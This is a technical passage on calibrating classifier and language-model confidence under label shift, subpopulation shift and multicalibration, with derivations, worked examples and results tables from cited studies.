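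The condition can only make the models as well calibrated on the target as on the source, and it is also unclear how well calibrated they were on the source. Dong and colleagues report source errors of 1.54%, 3.84% and 1.47% for three models, but their main tables list the same figures, with the same standard deviations, as the models' target errors after calibration with target labels.

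## Label shift, where the proportions of outcomes change

Correcting a calibration map for covariate shift requires a weight for every input, whereas correcting it for label shift requires only the share of positives in the target distribution when there are two outcomes. However, a sufficient score keeps the map valid under covariate shift but not under label shift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that label shift can miscalibrate even a classifier that is optimal on the source. They draw positives and negatives from two overlapping normal distributions, in equal numbers on the source, and use the exact $P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid X)$ as the score. On the target, 80% of cases are positive. By Bayes' rule, the proportion of positives on the target is 73% at a score of 0.4 and 86% at a score of 0.6,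 whereas a calibrated score would give 40% and 60%.

### A constant added to the log-odds

Write $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ for the shares of positives on the source and the target. On either distribution $D$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a positive as

$$\frac{P_D(Y=1 \mid X=x)}{P_D(Y=0 \mid X=x)} = \frac{P(X=x \mid Y=1)}{P(X=x \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi_D}{1-\pi_D}.$$

The first fraction on the right has no subscript because label shift leaves it unchanged. Dividing the target's equation by the source's cancels it, and taking logarithms leaves

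$$\text{logit}\,P_{\text{target}}(Y=1 \mid x) = \text{logit}\,P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid x) + \delta, \qquad \delta = \text{logit}(\pi_T) - \text{logit}(\pi_S).$$

This is the *prior correction*. The same formula is often written with one weight per outcome, $w_1 = \pi_T/\pi_S$ and $w_0 = (1-\pi_T)/(1-\pi_S)$:

$$p_{\text{target}} = \frac{w_1\,p_{\text{source}}}{w_1\,p_{\text{source}} + w_0\,(1-p_{\text{source}})}.$$

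With more than two classes, one multiplies each class's probability by its own weight and rescales so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the share of positives falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The overall odds of a positive fall from 1 to 0.25, so every case's odds shrink by a factor of four and $\delta = \ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$. A calibrated score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which fall to 1, so the true probability is now 0.5. A calibrated score of 0.5 now corresponds to a probability of 0.2. The uncorrected map is too high by 1.39 on the log-odds scale at every score strictly between 0 and 1. In probability, the error is largest at a score of 2/3, where the true rate is now 1/3.

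Temperature scaling alone can't make this correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and when the share of positives falls from 50% to 20%, that score should become 0.2. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and gives flagged cases a score of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. Both scores are exactly calibrated on a source where half the cases are positive. On a target where only 20% are positive, the true rates are 0.50 and 0.06, so both scores are too high. Changing the temperature moves both scores towards 0.5 or both away from it, which improves one and worsens the other. The temperature that minimises log loss on this target is 1, so temperature scaling fitted with unlimited target labels would still leave the scores unchanged.

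Platt scaling can express the correction with slope 1 and intercept $-1.39$. If the source map is a temperature or Platt map, the correction leaves its slope unchanged and adds $\delta$ to its intercept. For isotonic regression, the correction is applied to the value of each step.

The order of calibration and label-shift correction matters when the raw score is miscalibrated. Suppose a temperature of 2 calibrates the scores on the source, so that a raw 0.9 becomes 0.75. Correcting the 0.75 for the new proportions gives 0.43, which is the true rate on the target. Correcting the raw 0.9 first and then applying the temperature gives 0.60.

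### Why the score is enough

So far the correction applies to $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, while the calibration map receives only $S$. Label shift, as Tasche showed, survives this reduction whether or not the score is sufficient. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, give the argument for any summary $Z$ of the input, even a partly random one:

$$P(Z=z \mid Y=y) = \sum_x P(Z=z \mid X=x)\,P(X=x \mid Y=y).$$

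The first factor depends only on how one computes the summary, and label shift fixes the second, so the left side is the same on source and target. Taking $Z = S$ and repeating the Bayes calculation gives

$$\text{logit}\,r_{\text{target}}(s) = \text{logit}\,r_{\text{source}}(s) + \delta.$$

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) expresses the ideal target map as the ideal source map followed by the prior correction.

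Inputs A and B from the discussion of covariate shift both score 0.7 and are equally common on the source, where the model is right on 90% of A and 50% of B. Suppose the share of positives across all scores is 0.5 on the source and falls to 0.2 on the target. The model is then right on 69% of A and 20% of B. Because B contains more negatives and negatives have become more common, A now makes up 34% of the cases at this score and B 66%. Averaging gives $0.34 \times 0.69 + 0.66 \times 0.20 \approx 0.37$. Applying the correction directly to 0.7 also gives 0.37, and it doesn't require knowing about A and B.

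Then only $\pi_T$ is unknown. The support condition is also easy to meet, since it requires only that every outcome in the target also occurs in the source. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect label shift to be easier to handle than covariate shift because weighting outcomes means estimating one ratio per class, whereas weighting inputs usually means estimating a ratio of densities in many dimensions.

### Estimating the target share from a confusion matrix

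Counting the cases that a classifier flags on the target gives a biased estimate of $\pi_T$, because some flags are false and some positives go unflagged. The bias is easy to remove, since label shift keeps both error rates fixed. Let TPR be the share of positives that the classifier flags and FPR the share of negatives. The share of target cases it flags is

$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot\pi_T + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi_T), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_T = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

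The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) come from labelled source data, and $q$, the share of cases flagged, comes from unlabelled target data. With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and 32% of target cases flagged, the estimated share of positives in the target is $(0.32-0.2)/(0.8-0.2) = 0.2$, or 20%.

With $k$ classes, the error rates form a $k \times k$ confusion matrix, and one inverts it to solve for all the class weights. Researchers call this Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), because the classifier can be inaccurate and uncalibrated as long as the matrix is invertible. For two classes, this requires only that TPR and FPR differ.

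When TPR and FPR are close, though, the estimate is very noisy. With 1,000 target cases in the example, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by the difference of 0.6 raises that to 2.5 points for $\pi_T$. If TPR were 0.55 and FPR 0.45, the division would multiply any error in the flagged share by ten. The formula can also return a negative share. In the main example, it does so whenever the classifier flags fewer than 20% of cases. A variant called RLLS adds a penalty that pulls the estimated weights towards 1, their value when nothing has shifted.

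### Estimating it by expectation maximisation

The confusion matrix uses only whether a case is above or below the threshold, so a score of 0.99 counts the same as a score of 0.51. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed a procedure that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an instance of expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating missing labels and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them.

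Let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the source-calibrated probabilities for $m$ unlabelled target cases, and start with $\pi^{(0)} = \pi_S$. Each round has two steps:

1. Correct every probability as if the current estimate were the true share: $p_i^{(t)} = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(p_i) + \text{logit}(\pi^{(t)}) - \text{logit}(\pi_S)\big)$.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate: $\pi^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i^{(t)}$.

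The rounds stop when the estimate stops moving, and the last corrected probabilities are the calibrated confidences for the target.

In the running example, 32% of target cases score 0.8 and 68% score 0.2. The first round uses these scores uncorrected, and their average is $0.32 \times 0.8 + 0.68 \times 0.2 = 0.392$. Correcting the scores for a positive rate of 39.2% changes 0.8 to 0.72 and 0.2 to 0.14, which lowers the average to 0.325. Later rounds give 0.284, 0.257 and 0.240, and the sequence settles at 0.2, where the corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.06 and their average over the target cases is again 0.2.

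Garg and colleagues describe the same estimate as the share that makes the observed target scores most likely. They write the likelihood in terms of the class weights, and for two classes it comes to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \ln\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_S}\,p_i + \frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_S}\,(1-p_i)\right).$$

This function is concave, so there are no false peaks for the procedure to get stuck on.

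### Why EM needs a calibrated score

The likelihood is correct only if $p_i$ really is the probability of a positive on the source, given the score. Suppose the classifier in the example is overconfident and reports 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. It still flags the same 32% of target cases, so the confusion-matrix estimate remains 20%. EM now settles at $(0.32-0.1)/0.8 = 27.5\%$. More generally, if the two scores are $a$ and $1-a$, the error of its estimate is

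$$\hat\pi_T - \pi_T = \frac{(a-0.8)(1-2\pi_T)}{2a-1}.$$

This error is zero if the score is calibrated ($a = 0.8$) or if the target is as balanced as the source. Garg and colleagues derive an error of the same form for a threshold classifier on two normal distributions, which also grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

They also prove that EM's estimate converges to the true proportions as target data accumulate, provided the classifier is calibrated on the source and the score distributions of the classes are linearly independent. With two classes, independence means only that positives and negatives have different score distributions. With more classes, the whole vector of probabilities has to be calibrated, and calibrating each class separately isn't enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this requirement is circular, since calibration of the whole vector is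 hard to guarantee without strong assumptions.

When the condition roughly holds, EM is more accurate than the confusion-matrix method. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, EM's mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. When they gave EM probabilities calibrated only through the confusion matrix, the two methods did about equally well, so EM's advantage comes from the finer detail in the scores.

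### Results when label shift holds by construction

Podkopaev and Ramdas also test a more ordinary classifier on their two normal distributions, a linear discriminant with parameters estimated from data. They sort its scores into bins, measure the share of positives in each bin on the source, and apply the prior correction to each bin. The corrected confidences are almost perfectly calibrated on the target, while the uncorrected ones are clearly off. Weights estimated with BBSE work about as well as the true weights.

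Their error bound has one term for errors in the source map, which can grow by at most a factor of $2\kappa$, and another for errors in the estimated weights. Here $\kappa$ is the largest outcome weight divided by the smallest non-zero one. In the running example the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, so $\kappa = 4$. For two classes with exact weights, Sun and colleagues' analysis implies a tighter limit of $\kappa$, which errors approach only at one end of the scale. If the source map gives 0.99 where the true rate is 0.98, the corrected values are 0.961 and 0.925, so the error grows from one point to almost four. Near zero, the same correction shrinks errors by a factor of about four. High confidences therefore need the most careful calibration on the source when positives become rarer.

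Sun and colleagues assume that a few target labels are available. Their two-stage method fits the map on plentiful source labels and uses the target labels only to estimate the share of positives. The alternative is to fit a new map on the target labels alone. In their simulation, half of the source cases and 10% of the target cases are positive, with 1,000 labelled source cases and 100 labelled target cases. The raw score ranks cases well but is underconfident. They divide the avoidable part of the Brier score into *calibration loss*, from wrong probabilities, and *sharpness loss*, from giving the same probability to scores whose true rates differ.

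| Method | Calibration loss | Sharpness loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source map alone | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.029 |
| Prior correction alone | 0.026 | 0 | 0.035 |
| New map from 100 target labels | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Source map, then prior correction | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.013 |

The new map is fairly well calibrated, but its Brier score is the worst of the four. 100 labels support only about five bins, and merging so many scores worsens the Brier score more than recalibration improves it. The prior correction alone also fails, because it starts from uncalibrated scores.

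Sun and colleagues bound the number of target labels needed to bring the total loss below $\varepsilon$. The number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for the two-stage method, if source data are plentiful, and to $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for a new map. Cutting the loss to a hundredth would therefore require 100 times as many target labels with the two-stage method and 1,000 times as many with a new map. The two-stage method uses target labels only to estimate a proportion, so a hospital that knows the local prevalence of a disease from public statistics might need none. Sun and colleagues also sketch a proof that unlabelled target data, used with the maximum-likelihood estimate, give the same $1/\varepsilon$ rate.

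Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, take a different route and estimate the calibration error on the target directly, without target labels. Within a bin of scores, label shift implies

$$P_{\text{target}}(Y=1 \mid \text{bin}) = \frac{w_1\, P_{\text{source}}(Y=1,\ \text{bin})}{P_{\text{target}}(\text{bin})}.$$

The numerator can be calculated from labelled source data and an estimate of $w_1$, and the denominator from unlabelled target data. In the running example, 40% of source cases are both positive and scored 0.8, the weight is 0.4, and 32% of target cases are scored 0.8, so the rate is $0.4 \times 0.4 / 0.32 = 0.5$, the correct value. LaSCal picks the temperature that minimizes the average gap between such rates and the stated confidences.

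The experiments used image and text classifiers trained on sources with unequal class sizes, and targets resampled so that all classes were equally common. The table shows the calibration error summed over classes and multiplied by 100, averaged over four networks per dataset. The second-to-last column shows the lowest average among five other methods that use unlabelled target data.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Temperature scaling on source | Best of five others | LaSCal |
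|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 70.5 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 5.9 |
| Amazon (reviews, 5 star ratings) | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras, 20 species) | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

LaSCal beat source temperature scaling on all four, but it was clearly ahead of the other methods only on CIFAR-100. That result needs some caution because LaSCal produced much higher temperatures there than the other methods did. The LaSCal paper suggests that the optimisation may be the cause. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability near 1%. On a balanced target, these probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated class by class, but they are about as uninformative as a constant forecast.

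LaSCal also has the limits of temperature scaling. It looks for the best temperature on the target, which is 1 in the running example, so the prediction of 0.8 stays thirty percentage points too high. Combining LaSCal's error estimate with a map that has an intercept would avoid this. The description of the EM-based competitors doesn't specify whether their scores include the prior correction after calibration on the source, so the table doesn't show how LaSCal compares with the full two-stage correction.

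The error estimate may be the more useful part of the work. Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. They fixed the source at five negatives per positive and varied the target from that ratio to four positives per negative. The label-free estimate stayed close to the true calibration error throughout, though it became more variable as the shift grew. With 1,000 cases it was too high, and they say it needs around 4,000.

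The most recent of these methods, LEIP, estimates only the proportions (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*). It first counts the predicted classes of the target cases on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, applies the prior correction to each with the current counts, and adds the most probable class to those counts. Finally, it corrects all cases with the final proportions and counts the most probable classes again.

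The experiments compare LEIP with EM and RLLS on resampled versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The table shows 1,000 times the mean squared error of the class weights for the most extreme of three CIFAR-10 shifts. These results use 2,500 validation images and 50 random draws of the class proportions.

| Calibration on the source | RLLS (confusion matrix) | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
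| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Temperature scaling with a bias per class | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Vector scaling (a slope and a bias per class) | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Better calibration, shown down the rows, cuts EM's error to a fifteenth but barely changes that of RLLS, as one would expect from Garg and colleagues' theory. With temperature scaling, EM still has a much larger error than the confusion-matrix method, so the bias terms matter even before any correction for the target. LEIP beat EM throughout this table but did slightly worse on MNIST with plain temperature scaling.

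LEIP counts top predictions instead of averaging probabilities, so it depends on an accurate classifier, as Zhang and colleagues state. In the running example, its first count is 32% positive. Adjusting for that share lowers a predicted probability of 0.8 to 0.65, which is still a positive prediction, so the final count remains 32% and LEIP makes no correction. Better estimates of the proportions didn't reliably produce better predictions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the weights under the most extreme shift, accuracy rose slightly, but recall averaged across classes fell markedly.

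Every experiment here either simulates label shift or creates it by resampling classes. This keeps $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed by design, except in one test where Popordanoska and colleagues used reviews by new users and photographs from new camera sites. LaSCal still did much better than source temperature scaling in that test, but they had resampled the classes there too. EM can do serious harm on natural transfers between tasks.

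### More "yes" questions, or a harder test

For a language model, the label in label shift can be either the right answer to the question or whether the model's answer is correct. The same formula applies to both, but it corrects different probabilities and requires different assumptions in each case.

For a model that answers yes/no questions and whose score is the probability of "yes", the label is the correct answer to each question. If the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the prior correction lowers confidence in a "yes" from 0.8 to 0.5. It raises confidence in a "no" from 0.8 to 0.94, because the probability of "yes" falls from 0.2 to 0.06. If the model answers 80% of each kind of question correctly, as in the running example, its accuracy is 80% both before and after the shift. Someone who tracked only correctness would therefore see no label shift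 and make no correction, although every "yes" held with 0.8 confidence would now be thirty points overconfident.

Suppose the test gets harder, so that the model is right on 60% of questions instead of 80%, while "yes" and "no" stay equally common. Correcting for the proportions of "yes" and "no" would then change nothing. But if the outcome $Y$ is whether the answer is correct, as defined so far for language models, the odds of being right have fallen from 4 to 1.5. Correcting for this drop lowers a confidence of 0.8 to 0.6 and one of 0.9 to 0.77.

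This second correction assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same within right answers and within wrong answers. That is weaker than strict label shift, because the derivation for $r(s)$ uses only $P(S \mid Y)$. A move from history to chemistry would not violate this assumption if the scores kept the same distribution in each group. Randomly discarding some of the questions that the model gets right would satisfy the assumption exactly.

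Tests rarely get harder that way. More often they contain more hard questions, on which even right answers come with less confidence. Suppose the model's score is either high or low:

| | Share right | High score when right | High score when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Hard questions | 50% | 50% | 30% |

In the source data, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 70% correctly. The calibration map fitted to this data assigns a confidence of 0.84 to a high score and 0.46 to a low one. In the target data, three quarters of the questions are hard and accuracy is 60%. The true rates of correct answers there are 0.76 for high scores and 0.43 for low scores, so the uncorrected map is too high by 8 and 3 percentage points, respectively.

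High scores have become less common, partly because fewer answers are right and partly because right answers now get high scores less often (65% of the time instead of 76%). The confusion matrix and EM estimators both attribute the whole drop to lower accuracy, which they estimate at 43%. Correcting for that estimate lowers the two confidences to 0.63 and 0.21, which are too low by 13 and 22 points, much larger errors than without the correction. The unlabelled scores can't reveal the problem, because with only two score values an accuracy of 43% reproduces the observed counts exactly. Testing the assumption that right and wrong answers each keep the same score distribution requires a score with more than two values.

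## Subpopulation shift, where the mix of groups changes

The harder test, in which the share of hard questions rises from half to three quarters, is a subpopulation shift. The model's reliability within each group, easy or hard, stays the same, and only the groups' shares change. The groups could also be hospitals, languages or the customers of different companies. Whether the calibration map transfers depends on whether the groups have the same reliability function and, if they don't, on whether one can tell which group a case belongs to.

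### A weighted average over groups

Let $K$ be the group a case belongs to. In group $k$, let $f_k(s)$ be the share of cases that get score $s$ (a density, if scores are continuous) and $r_k(s)$ the share of those cases with outcome 1. Subpopulation shift leaves both unchanged. It changes only $\lambda_D(k)$, the share of group $k$ in distribution $D$. Since group $k$ supplies $\lambda_D(k) f_k(s)$ of all cases at score $s$,

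$$r_D(s) = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_D(k)\, f_k(s)\, r_k(s)}{\sum_k \lambda_D(k)\, f_k(s)}.$$

Suppose that at a score of 0.8, groups A and B have densities of 0.3 and 0.1 and true rates of 0.9 and 0.6. If the two groups are equally common on the source,

$$r_{\text{source}}(0.8) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.825.$$

If the target is 10% A and 90% B,

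$$r_{\text{target}}(0.8) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.675.$$

The source map is 15 points too high on the target, although nothing has changed within either group. Group A makes up only 10% of the target but a quarter of the target cases at this score, because its cases receive this score three times as often as group B's.

Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the outcomes themselves. The true rate is then 1 in one group and 0 in the other at every score, and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

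### Shared, known and hidden differences

If every group has the same reliability function $r$, it factors out of the sum, and $r_D(s) = r(s)$ whatever the group shares. One map then works for every mix, even if one group tends to get much higher scores than another, and nobody needs to know which group a case belongs to.

If the functions differ but the group of each case is known, one can fit a map per group, $g(s,k) = r_k(s)$. This map doesn't depend on the groups' shares, so it transfers to every mix of these groups without any target data. If only the target's overall shares are known, one can put them into the formula to get a single map that is right for that target. In the example, the single map gives 0.675 to every case with a score of 0.8. Using the separate values of 0.9 and 0.6 instead lowers the Brier score among those cases by 0.017.

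If the functions differ and the group is hidden, no single map of the score serves every mix. Let $a$ be the share of A. The formula becomes

$$r(0.8) = 0.6 + 0.3 \times \frac{3a}{1+2a},$$

which climbs steadily from 0.6 to 0.9 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, so any fixed output is right for at most one value of $a$. The same argument works for any two groups that both produce a score and have different true rates there, because a group's weight at that score always rises with its share. The best one can do without knowing $a$ is to limit the damage. An output of 0.75 is never more than fifteen points off.

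In an intermediate case, the group is recorded for the source but not for the target. Because $f_k$ is fixed, one can estimate each group's target share from unlabelled scores, just as one estimates the share of each outcome under label shift. In the harder test, 86% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones get a high score, as do 51.5% of all target questions. The estimated share of easy questions is therefore $(0.515-0.40)/(0.86-0.40) = 0.25$, which is correct, and the mixture formula then gives the true rates of 0.76 and 0.43. The label-shift estimators used the same 51.5% but made the map worse, because they attributed the whole drop in high scores to lower accuracy. Estimating the group share requires the groups to have different score distributions and assumes that only the mix has changed.

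### When the input reveals the group

Whether subpopulation shift counts as covariate shift depends on the input. For any input $x$,

$$P_D(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \sum_k P_D(K=k \mid X=x)\; P(Y=1 \mid X=x, K=k),$$

and only the first factor can depend on $D$. If one can read the group from the input, that factor is always 0 or 1, so $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed and the shift is a covariate shift. The importance weight of an input is simply $\lambda_{\text{target}}(k)/\lambda_{\text{source}}(k)$ for its group, which is 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B in the example. As with label shift, this leaves only one number per group to estimate. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, likewise treat a test on a single group as a covariate shift, with a weight that is constant inside the group and zero outside it.

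A change in the mix of groups can change $P(Y \mid X)$ if the input doesn't reveal the group. Suppose users ask "Can I turn right at a red light?" without naming a country, and the model answers yes. That is correct in most of the United States but wrong in Britain. As the share of British users grows, the same answer to the same prompt is correct less often. This looks like concept shift to an engineer who logs only prompts, answers and grades.

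A calibration map receives only the score, which may not identify an example's group even when the input does. In that case, the remedy is to let the map use more of the input.

### Multicalibration

A separate map for each group works well for a few groups that don't overlap, but language models serve many overlapping groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score that is perfectly calibrated overall can be too high for citations in functional analysis and too low for the capitals of US states. A question can be both "about mathematics" and "at high-school level", and separate maps for those two groups would give it two different probabilities. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on algorithmic fairness, requires one prediction to be calibrated in all the groups at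 once.

Let $p(X)$ be the final probability, which may depend on the whole input, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a class of functions of the input. Then $p$ is multicalibrated on the source with respect to $\mathcal{C}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[c(X)\,(Y - p(X)) \,\big|\, p(X)=v\big] = 0$$

for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every value $v$ that $p$ takes. This is the form that Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) use in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. If $c$ equals 1 everywhere, the condition is ordinary calibration. If $c$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is calibration within that group. Other functions count some inputs more heavily than others, which is what a distribution shift does.

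Robustness follows in one line. Suppose the target differs from the source by a covariate shift whose importance weight $w$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$. For every $v$ that occurs on the target,

$$P_{\text{target}}(Y=1 \mid p(X)=v) - v = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,(Y-p(X)) \mid p(X)=v\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X) \mid p(X)=v\big]} = 0.$$

The first equality is the weighting identity for covariate shift, and the second is the definition of multicalibration. It is enough that $\mathcal{C}$ contains $w$, so nobody has to know $w$ or look at the target.

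When only the group shares change, $w$ is constant within each group, so it is a weighted sum of group indicators. The condition is linear in $c$, so if it holds for each indicator, it holds for every such sum. A prediction that is calibrated within every group is therefore calibrated on every mix of those groups. In the example, cases with a score of 0.8 must get a prediction of 0.9 if they are from A and 0.6 if they are from B. A map that uses only the score cannot separate the two groups.

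Detommaso and colleagues describe a standard procedure for building such a prediction:

1. Round the current predictions to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each pair of a group and a predicted value, measure the average gap between outcome and prediction on labelled data.
3. Take the pair whose squared gap, multiplied by how common the pair is, is largest, and add the gap to the predictions of its cases.
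4. Round again and repeat until every gap is within the tolerance.

Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps it, so one pass isn't enough. The procedure still ends, because the corrections keep lowering the Brier score, and for a tolerance $\alpha$ it takes fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds. Prompts don't come with group labels, so Detommaso and colleagues create them by clustering the prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) or by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

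### What the transfer theorems promise

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) were the first to turn this property into a guarantee for unknown targets, in *Universal adaptability*. They wanted to estimate the average outcome in a target population, such as its death rate, from labelled source data. The usual method estimates importance weights from a *propensity score*, the probability $\sigma(x)$ that a case with input $x$ came from the source. This has to be repeated for every target. Their method fits $p$ once on the source and averages it over the target's unlabelled inputs.

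Let $\Sigma$ be a class of propensity models, and let $\mathcal{C}$ contain the weight function $c_\sigma(x) = (1-\sigma(x))/\sigma(x)$ of each one. Suppose that $\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[c(X)(Y-p(X))]\big| \le \alpha$ for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$. Then on any target that differs by covariate shift, the error of the averaged prediction exceeds that of the weighted estimate with the best-fitting model in $\Sigma$ by at most

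$$\alpha + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big|c_\sigma(X) - w(X)\big|$$

for any $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$. If the class contains the true weights, the second term is zero.

Kim and colleagues call their condition multicalibration, but it does not condition on $p(X)=v$. They note that others call this weaker version *multiaccuracy*, and *HappyMap* (2023) confirms that it is enough for their result. A calibration map needs more than multiaccuracy. Suppose half of a group's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.5 and are right 60% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, yet both stated probabilities are off by ten percentage points.

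Ye and Li's transfer theorem fills this gap. It adds a second class, $\mathcal{B}$, of conditions that one wants to hold on the target, such as calibration among predictions between 0.7 and 0.8. On the source, the prediction has to satisfy the tolerance for every product of a weight function $\tilde w$ and a function $b$ from $\mathcal{B}$. For 0/1 outcomes and functions $b$ between 0 and 1, the argument is short:

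$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[b\,(Y-p)]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w\,b\,(Y-p)]\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\tilde w\,b\,(Y-p)]\big| + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}|w - \tilde w| \le \alpha + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}|w-\tilde w|.$$

When $b$ is 1 everywhere, this bounds the error of the average, as in Kim and colleagues' setting. When $b$ is 1 on a range of predictions and 0 elsewhere, it bounds the calibration error in that range, so calibration also transfers. The error grows gradually with the distance between the true weights and the nearest weights in the class.

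### Tests on surveys and simulations

Kim and colleagues tested their method on two US health surveys linked to death records. The source, NHANES, had 20,050 adults, and the target, NHIS, had 19,738. In NHANES, 13.7% of respondents were 75 or over, compared with 6.8% in NHIS, and 27.7% died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in NHIS. The table shows the size of the error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points. The multicalibrated forest is the random forest in the column before it, corrected on source data.

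| Target group | Source average | Propensity weights | Weights fitted per group | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

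The correction reduced the forest's error in eleven of the twelve reported subgroups, all except people aged 75 and over. It did about as well as weights fitted separately to each group, although it was fitted without target data. For the youngest group it still estimated a death rate of about 4.0% when the true rate was 2.2%. These are errors in group averages, so they test multiaccuracy and provide little information about calibration at each predicted value.

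In a second test by Kim and colleagues, the error depended on the class of functions used to correct the prediction. They took 31,319 online opt-in interviews about voting as the source and made the shift towards a better sample increasingly extreme. A prediction corrected with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, kept a low error throughout. One corrected with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable errors when a logistic model had generated it.

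In Ye and Li's simulations, which use a numerical outcome, trees reduced both bias and squared error much more than linear or constant corrections did. The targets were curved regions of the input space and weighted versions of the source. Ye and Li suggest trees as the safer default when little is known about the coming shift, but the voting data show that this default can fail too.

Ye and Li simulated four demographic groups with different average outcomes, then removed the group variables from both the model and the correction step. No choice of correction functions, even trees, reduced the bias within groups much, because the remaining inputs didn't distinguish the groups. When they made the group variables available, even a constant correction for each group reduced the bias, unless the model had already accounted for the groups.

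### Calibration on several domains at once

With labelled data from several hospitals or regions, one can look for a score that has the same reliability function in all of them, as Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) do in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. In their hypothetical example, a classifier gives patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The difference suggests that the classifier relies on something local, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. If a score has the same reliability function everywhere, a single map can calibrate it on every domain, and any score that is already calibrated on every domain has the same reliability function everywhere.

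A classifier that is calibrated on each domain is also calibrated on any mixture of them, by the mixture formula with $r_k(s)=s$. For domains outside the mixture, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration carries over only in simple models. In one model, some features have the same normal distribution given the outcome in every domain, while the relation between $d$ spurious features and the outcome varies. A linear classifier that is calibrated on more than $2d$ domains must then give the spurious features zero weight, except in cases of probability zero, so it is calibrated on every other domain of this kind. With ten spurious features, this requires at least 21 domains. The proof also assumes unlimited data from each domain, and they describe it as more a motivation for their methods than a justification.

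They tried three ways of recalibrating on several domains. The simplest is isotonic regression on the pooled data. "Robust" isotonic regression minimises the largest squared error across the domains. The third, CLOvE, retrains the top layers of the network with a penalty for calibration error in each domain. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs, for networks that had standard training before recalibration.

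| Test data | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (land use from satellite images, worst unseen region) | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, unseen hospital) | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
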